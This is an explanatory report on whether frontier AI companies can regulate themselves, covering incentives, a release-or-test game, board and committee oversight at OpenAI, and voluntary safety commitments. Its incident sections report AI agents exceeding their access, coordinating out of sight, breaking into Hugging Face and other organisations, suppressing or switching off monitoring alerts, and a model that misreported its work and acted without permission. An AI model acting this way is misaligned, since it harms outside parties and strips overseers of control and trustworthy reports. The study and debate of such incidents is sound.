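Sacks gave the most forceful version of the incentives argument on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if a model enables a seriously damaging cyberattack. According to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably, so giving up some power for reliability after the Hugging Face attack was good business. If he is right, self-interest would lead companies to take most of the precautions a regulator would require.

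Amodei disagrees with Sacks on much else but has seen similar pressure in hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies usually take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He calls this the "Race to the Top", though he concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

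Insurers could add to the pressure. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect the company beforehand, demand safeguards and charge more where they are weak. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) argues that this has considerable potential in frontier AI, partly because insurers could adjust their demands as they learned how serious the risks were. But the paper's argument rests on the ordinary incentives being too weak. Competition favours the short term. Safety research is also expensive at the start, and rivals can use much of it without paying, so each company does less of it than the industry needs.

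#### Why companies don't bear the full cost

The more basic weakness of self-regulation is that a company pays only for the harm that courts, customers and insurers make it pay for, while others bear the rest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained to AP that the companies are pursuing a $10 trillion goal while telling people that success might well end human life. He compared this to Russian roulette.

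Lawsuits can move some of the cost of an accident back to the company that caused it, but they do this least reliably for the worst accidents. If a company worth $2 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a fifth of the damage, even if every victim won in court.

Events in 2026 give the incentives argument only modest support. On the day of the *New York Times* article about the ignored warnings, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports, and investors still made its share offering the largest ever. However, Altman postponed OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that safety problems do have financial consequences. The Hugging Face attack was also a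 weak test of how investors react to safety failures, because it injured nobody and did little economic damage. Investors can react to an accident after it happens, but they have much less information for judging the risk beforehand.

The natural reply is to make companies pay for more of the harm through liability, but liability is also a form of external regulation. A legislature or court must decide what a victim has to prove before the threat of a lawsuit can restrain companies. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, wants AI developers to meet the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. The European Union has already chosen this route, and its strict liability rules start on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

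### The release-or-test game

Joshua Saxe, an executive at an AI security firm, told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's security looked like that of a lab more focused on beating its competitors than on securing its systems. A simple game with invented numbers can show how a company might put competition ahead of security even if its executives would rather be careful.

Two firms have each finished a model and must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release now or test first.

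- Each firm makes a profit of 10 if they move together, whether they both release now or both test. If only one releases now, it makes 14 and the other makes 4.
- The expected public harm is 20 from each untested release and 4 from each tested one. "Expected" means the average over everything that might happen, including the likely case in which nothing goes wrong.
- Each firm bears 5 per cent of the harm from its own release, through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. That is 1 for an untested model and 0.2 for a tested one.

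Subtracting a firm's share of the harm from its profit gives these payoffs:

| | Firm B tests first | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests first** | A: 9.8, B: 9.8 | A: 3.8, B: 13 |
| **Firm A releases now** | A: 13, B: 3.8 | A: 9, B: 9 |

If Firm B tests, Firm A gets 9.8 by testing too and 13 by releasing now. If B releases now, A gets 3.8 by testing and 9 by releasing now. So A does better by releasing now whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms release now and get 9 each, although each would get 9.8 if both tested.

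Each firm loses only 0.8 by ending up there. The public loses far more, because total expected harm rises from 8 to 40. The two firms together bear 1.6 of those extra 32 units, and other people bear the remaining 30.4.

Sacks thinks the firms could simply promise each other to test, and wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the companies to agree not to build it. In this game, though, a firm that expects its rival to keep the promise gains 3.2 by breaking it. An agreement between rivals to hold back products may also violate competition law. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, while Sacks suspects the companies of wanting a cartel.

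#### What would make the firms test?

One way is to penalize every untested release. If its rival tests, a firm will test only if the penalty exceeds 3.2 (13 minus 9.8). If its rival releases without testing, the penalty has to exceed 5.2 (9 minus 3.8). A penalty above 5.2 therefore makes testing the better choice for each firm, whatever its rival does. These figures assume that inspectors catch every untested release. If they catch only half, the penalty has to exceed 10.4.

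The other way is to increase the share of the harm, *s*, that each firm bears. If its rival tests, a firm gets 10 − 4*s* from testing and 14 − 20*s* from releasing now, so testing is better once *s* passes 25 per cent. If its rival releases now, the firm gets 4 − 4*s* from testing and 10 − 20*s* from releasing now, so testing is better only once *s* passes 37.5 per cent.

Between 25 and 37.5 per cent, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. If each expects the other to test, both test and neither has a reason to switch, but if each expects the other to release, both release. In this range, it helps if the firms trust each other or if an outside evaluator can confirm that the rival is testing. Below 25 per cent, trust alone doesn't help, because a firm does better by releasing even when it is certain its rival will test. The company that could pay for only a fifth of its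 damage would be in this lower range.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches some related conclusions with a much more detailed mathematical model, in which one company provides an AI model and others build on it. In this model, higher fines for accidents and subsidies for safety work both increase investment in safety. But an excessively strict safety standard could drive the provider out of the market. That can't happen in the simple game, where a firm that tests always makes some profit.

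#### What the game leaves out

Real companies release one model after another. Suppose each firm keeps testing until its rival cheats by releasing early, and then releases early itself in every later round. A firm that cheats gains 3.2 in that round and loses 0.8 in every later one. Cheating leaves it no better off if it gives each round at least 80 per cent of the weight it gives the round before. Self-regulation could therefore work between two patient firms that can see each other's testing. It would break down if one of them believed that the next model would settle the race, because later rounds would then hardly matter to that firm.

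The game also has only two firms, and they are equals. With six firms, one that refuses to wait can spoil the arrangement for the rest. A firm with a large lead could test without losing many customers. Tests always help in the game, but real tests can miss dangers. The game leaves out the good an earlier release might do, such as speeding up the search for a drug.

Finally, the firms in the game care only about money. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. Executives who cared about other people's losses would act as if their firm bore a larger share of the harm, and if they cared enough, they would test even if no law required it. The public would then be relying on those executives to continue caring and to stay in their jobs.

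### Can an insider say no?

An internal oversight body can start work long before a regulator has anything to review. It can examine a model during training and raise concerns that nobody can yet prove. It can also discuss a weakness without revealing it to potential attackers. Engineers will probably speak more openly to a colleague than to an official who can fine their employer.

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is meant to combine these advantages with some independence from management. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he suggests that each company give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, much the same access as its employees have. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. He cites as a precedent the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic unilaterally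 committed to the idea in September and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

The writer Dave Karpf thinks the comparison with banks shows the problem, because the government requires bank supervision and backs it with large fines. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who will pay the evaluators' salaries. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that if evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

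Sacks, from the other side of politics, has the same doubt about METR, which he calls "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company that dislikes one auditor's findings could hire another the following year.

Employees are in a weaker position than any auditor because the company can dismiss them. In October three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and they posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", the Los Angeles Times reported. This is only their account, but even if it is unfair, it could discourage colleagues from speaking up. The two employees who warned about OpenAI's testing did so early, as an internal system should encourage, but it made no difference because the executives they warned were responsible for the release date. Formal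 power isn't always enough either. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

Better design could solve some of these problems. For example, companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei includes embedded evaluators among the principles he wants Congress to put into law. A legal requirement would meet Karpf's main objection, but it might also make the evaluators less useful, because staff may speak more carefully if they know a conversation could lead to a penalty. A company would therefore still need internal colleagues with whom staff can raise half-formed worries.

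### China and the fear of heavy-handed government

In June 2026 Sacks warned that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves new medicines, could erase America's lead over China. "We're only six to nine months ahead", he said, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins." On Sacks's figures, a six-month approval process could use up the entire lead. But the delay would not grow by six months with every new model, because a company could train the next one while it waited for approval of the last.

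This argument is hard to use in defense of self-regulation because it counts against any delay, whoever orders it. A pause that Anthropic chooses for itself gives Chinese developers just as much time as one that Congress imposes. Yet in September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. He can't easily maintain that every month counts while also holding that the two leading companies are free to slow down.

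Amodei proposes protecting the lead over China and then using part of it for safety work. He wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. How much time this would allow for safety work depends on how far behind China is. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says he thinks the gap is too wide for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement.

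A stronger argument for self-regulation is that a company that slows down by choice can speed up again as soon as a Chinese rival catches up, whereas an agency might first have to change a rule. American law also has little power over what foreign developers do abroad. Suppose the release-or-test game included a third firm, in a country where the penalty doesn't apply. If the penalty persuades the two American firms to test, the expected public harm falls from 60 to 28, but the foreign firm releases first and takes some of their customers, which gives them a fair complaint. A law could reduce this problem by covering every model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based, although it would do little about models that people download and run themselves.

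An agreement with China would ease the problem, but Sacks thinks one is very unlikely. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Some opponents of regulation worry more about the US government than about China. Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), and governments often write bad laws in a panic. In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono warns against "heavy-handed" rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). He doesn't ask Congress to do nothing, though. He thinks the threat of a presidential veto could push it towards a lighter law that deals with the main concerns.

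Amodei shares some of the fear. He would limit the government's power to block a model to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism. The Fable 5 shutdown shows why a company might want such limits in law, since the government intervened even though oversight had been left to the companies. But a statute would also give officials a permanent power to block models, and its limits would protect a company only if the courts enforced them against a president who disliked that company.

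## What have internal oversight bodies done when safety and business conflicted?

Companies rarely publish their oversight bodies' decisions, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, court testimony and former insiders, and most of it concerns OpenAI. This evidence probably makes the bodies look worse than they are, since a committee that quietly talked an executive out of a bad launch would leave no public record. A few cases since 2019 are still documented well enough to follow.

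### Google's council and Microsoft's test in India

In 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published AI principles. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help apply them. The council's eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but they had no power to block a product.

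Google alone chose the council's members, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council and going "back to the drawing board". The council had lasted nine days and never met. Its closure shows how easily a company can abolish a body that exists only because the company announced it, but offers no evidence on how outside advisers would handle a dangerous product.

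Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had the more definite job of approving OpenAI's most capable models before release. In late 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had skipped the board's approval. He said the board found out about the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

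Nobody had told OpenAI's own directors about the missing approval either, according to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*. One director heard about it from an employee in a hallway while leaving a six-hour board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The test was small and apparently did no serious harm. But the approval rule only worked if the product team asked for approval, and neither company announced any penalty for failing to ask.

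### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than either of those bodies. In 2023 a charity controlled the company, and the charity's board could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. The board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley).

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman. The only reason they gave publicly at the time was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent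 pattern of lying".

Altman returned within five days. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and learned of his firing only minutes before the public, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever, one of those directors, signed their letter. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Under the settlement, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

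The new directors had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers attributed his firing to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also criticised the old board for acting in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

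If the summary is right, the crisis wasn't directly a conflict between safety and business. But directors who rely on a chief executive for information can't oversee safety once they stop believing him, whatever caused the mistrust. The board was not hearing about things like the Bing test.

#### Toner and McCauley against Taylor and Summers

Toner and McCauley joined OpenAI's board thinking its unusual structure might make self-governance possible. In May 2024 they wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to start regulating, though they warned that badly designed rules could burden smaller companies.

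Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused Altman's dismissal, said they had found him "highly forthcoming", and pointed to improvements such as a new safety committee. They too said they supported effective regulation, so the two pairs disagreed mostly about whether OpenAI's governance had failed. Neither pair was neutral, since one had lost its board seats in the settlement and the other had gained them.

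Toner and McCauley's argument doesn't depend on whether Altman was honest. The directors had a legal right to dismiss him but couldn't make the dismissal last, because the staff and Microsoft could take most of what made the company valuable elsewhere. Any future board that dismisses a popular chief executive over safety will face the same threat. But these directors also made it easier for their opponents by giving the staff almost no explanation and failing to prepare Microsoft. A board that had published its evidence on the first day might have kept enough employees to survive, so the episode is stronger evidence against unprepared boards than against boards in general.

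### A safety committee, after the safety team's leaders left

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's team for keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and said he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities.

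Less than two weeks later, the board set up the Safety and Security Committee. Fortune pointed out that Altman's seat on it was awkward because Leike had complained about the leadership. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee became independent of management that September, and Altman was no longer a member.

The committee later delayed models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said that at other times it had delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review, and that management had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony.

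This is the clearest evidence that an internal body at a frontier developer can slow a launch, and it dates from before the public scandals of that summer. It is hard to judge how much it proves, because the dates and reasons for the delays aren't public. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respected the committee, or that the committee never asked for a delay that would have seriously hurt the business.

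### The Hugging Face breach

On the day Kolter testified, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Not For Private Gain.

- **Late May:** An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
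- **27 June:** Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advise that stopping the test "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents' activity crashes an internal service. OpenAI patches it, and testing resumes on 7 July.
- **11 July:** Agents begin breaking into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents eventually take part.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it.
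- **20 July:** OpenAI connects the attack to its own models, and it says so publicly the next day.

OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The company had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to calling this a rogue AI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, in remarks that Governance Intelligence reprinted.

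The public doesn't know whether the Safety and Security Committee heard any of these warnings. OpenAI's August account of the breach doesn't mention the committee. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has given the committee oversight of the investigation, which is its only confirmed role and began after the damage.

The committee had the authority to ask about the tests, because the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general cover how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. But the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a briefing before a major release would not have covered it. The committee's members are also part-time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff.

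Changes in safety staff may have made this worse. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. The *Financial Times* reported in August that in July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Since the breach, OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These changes are sensible and would probably have helped in June. But they mainly strengthen management's own controls, and OpenAI doesn't mention any duty to report such alerts to the committee.

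### The pauses and the shelved model

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then gradually resumed them as it tightened security.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It slowed work on Astra and paused internal uses that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the breach. The company was following its own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

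On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) linked the pause to the escaped model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the breach and the Astra tests as reasons. It also estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being watched, which suggests that the monitoring is more than symbolic. OpenAI describes these as the company's decisions and doesn't mention the board or its committee.

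On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It did this six months after dropping its general pledge to pause. It is unclear whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the board's safety and risk committee took part in these decisions. The 2025 duty to inform the Trust applied to decisions to go ahead with a model, so a decision to stop would not have triggered it.

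OpenAI paused training again in September, after an internal research model used a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, while Press Trust of India gave 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, with a ban on internet access for frontier training. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

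#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made its most visible sacrifice on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, when it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account carried by Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

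Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but also less safe, and OpenAI told CBS News that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

OpenAI gave up some business by scrapping the release, but it still had new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

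The accounts of the decision attribute it to the company, with Jain explaining why, and don't credit the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) presents the training pauses and the withheld model as deliberate pacing. It adds that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves open whether either body reviewed this one. The committee might have insisted on withholding the model, approved a decision that management had already made, or heard about it afterwards.

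### What changed in the autumn

The OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee in September. He is a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The foundation says he will be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to meet the attorneys general's demand for a second director who serves the foundation alone. It also gives the committee another member who can question technical claims without relying on the company's engineers.

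The committee's independence was tested almost immediately. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter to the directors, the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and others, they asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI's research leaders responded publicly that an investigation had found violations of the rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Outsiders can't tell which side is right. An inquiry by the committee would carry more weight than a statement from the managers who stood by the dismissals, but it is not publicly known whether the committee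 has looked into the matter.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI tied the scheme to its commitments under the White House accord.

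Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the assessors have much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restriction matters because the early warnings in May and June came from ordinary employees, and a worried engineer is less likely to approach an assessor who has to tell the company.

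#### California sues

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and said the attack was only one of 80 known incidents.

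Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He claims that the company created a public nuisance and deceived the public with its promises about safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he cites OpenAI's own early-October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found, and says it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

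Bonta was also one of the two attorneys general who accepted the committee's oversight as a safeguard when OpenAI restructured in 2025. A year later, he is asking a court to impose changes instead of leaving them to the committee.

### Does restraint come only after a scandal?

In 2026, OpenAI stopped valuable training runs and gave up a finished model, though no AI statute required it to. This could mean that self-regulation worked, or that companies held back only after their models had harmed someone and the public had found out. The two readings can be compared by looking at what prompted each decision.

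| Decision in 2026 | What set it off | Had the models involved harmed outsiders first? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops risky research runs, July | The Hugging Face breach | Yes |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, 7 August | Internal tests of hacking ability | No |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, by 18 August | The breach and the Astra tests | Yes, in the breach |
| Anthropic pauses some tests and training, by 31 August | Not clear; it followed break-ins at three organisations | Yes |
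| OpenAI pauses again, September | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Unclear |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Internal tests of honesty and respect for limits | No |

The second reading is too strong if taken literally. OpenAI slowed Astra and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, before either model was known to have hurt anyone. The two delays that Kolter described came even earlier, when the company was under much less scrutiny.

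But both of the Astra decisions came after the breach, when senators, state officials and journalists were watching OpenAI closely. By late September, OpenAI also had less to lose than usual from restraint, because Anthropic had called for the whole industry to slow down and Altman had agreed. In the release-or-test game, a firm gives up less by testing when it expects its rival to test too. We can't tell from these cases whether OpenAI would have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra under less scrutiny and with a competitor about to launch.

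The best comparison is between OpenAI's two responses in July. Early in the month, OpenAI knew that agents had crashed an internal service, and it resumed testing within three days. Late in the month, after Hugging Face had gone public, it stopped a much wider range of work and kept parts of it on hold for weeks. The leaders involved hadn't understood the earlier signs, so publicity wasn't the only difference. But an internal team had seen the essential facts in May, so even if ignorance rather than commercial pressure explains the early decision, internal oversight had failed to get those facts to the people who needed them.

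The pauses are also better evidence about managers than about oversight bodies. Executives announced each of them, and there is no public sign that a board committee or trust forced one on an unwilling company. Oversight bodies matter most when they have to stop a chief executive who wants to go ahead. The closest the industry has publicly come to such a confrontation was in November 2023, when the directors lost.

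OpenAI could clear up part of this itself. Its agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to state in the first report when the committee delayed a release and what it knew before the Hugging Face breach.

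## Have the companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise more easily than they can judge a pause after a scandal, because nobody knows what the company would otherwise have done. Frontier developers have made joint promises to governments three times, in July 2023, May 2024 and September 2026, and most also have their own safety frameworks. The leading companies have done most of what they promised about testing and reporting. Their record is weaker on promises that would require them to give up secrecy or time, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened rules that might one day have stopped them.

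### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 President Biden's White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Eight more, including Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, with outside testers as well as their own
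- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models against theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them
- publish what their models can and can't do
- study the risks of AI to society
- put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer

These promises covered less than they seemed to. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version applied only to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

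At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. xAI signed these, though it had not signed the 2023 commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to say what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

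### How the companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

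The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Meta 67 and Nvidia 50. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and none got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. OpenAI lost a point because its documents didn't show that its trust and safety team had enough resources or authority.

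Scores based on public documents can be too low. A company may guard its model weights well and say little about it, since describing its defences would help a thief. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, most of the 2023 commitments didn't oblige companies to publish any evidence.

The scores can also be too high. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The companies' highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-made sound and images, came partly from firms that got the points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images.

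The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. OpenAI would probably have tested its models for dangerous capabilities even if it had made no commitment at the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

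### Did the companies keep the Seoul promise?

Most of the large American developers published a framework by the February 2025 deadline. xAI had only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took six. METR counted twelve published frameworks in late 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one.

The twelve published frameworks scored poorly in a December 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues, which graded them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or said at what level of capability it would stop development. The missing stopping point matters most here, because the Seoul promise to hold back a model means little if a company never says when that promise applies.

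The study graded the text of the frameworks. Checking whether a company follows its framework is harder, as a dispute over Google shows. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both could argue their case because the commitments call for "public transparency" but set no deadline for publishing test results.

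The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts gives each company a letter grade for its safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and xAI and Meta got D. No company got better than D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities. The panel grades companies against its own idea of good practice, which is stricter than anything they promised, so a D doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment.

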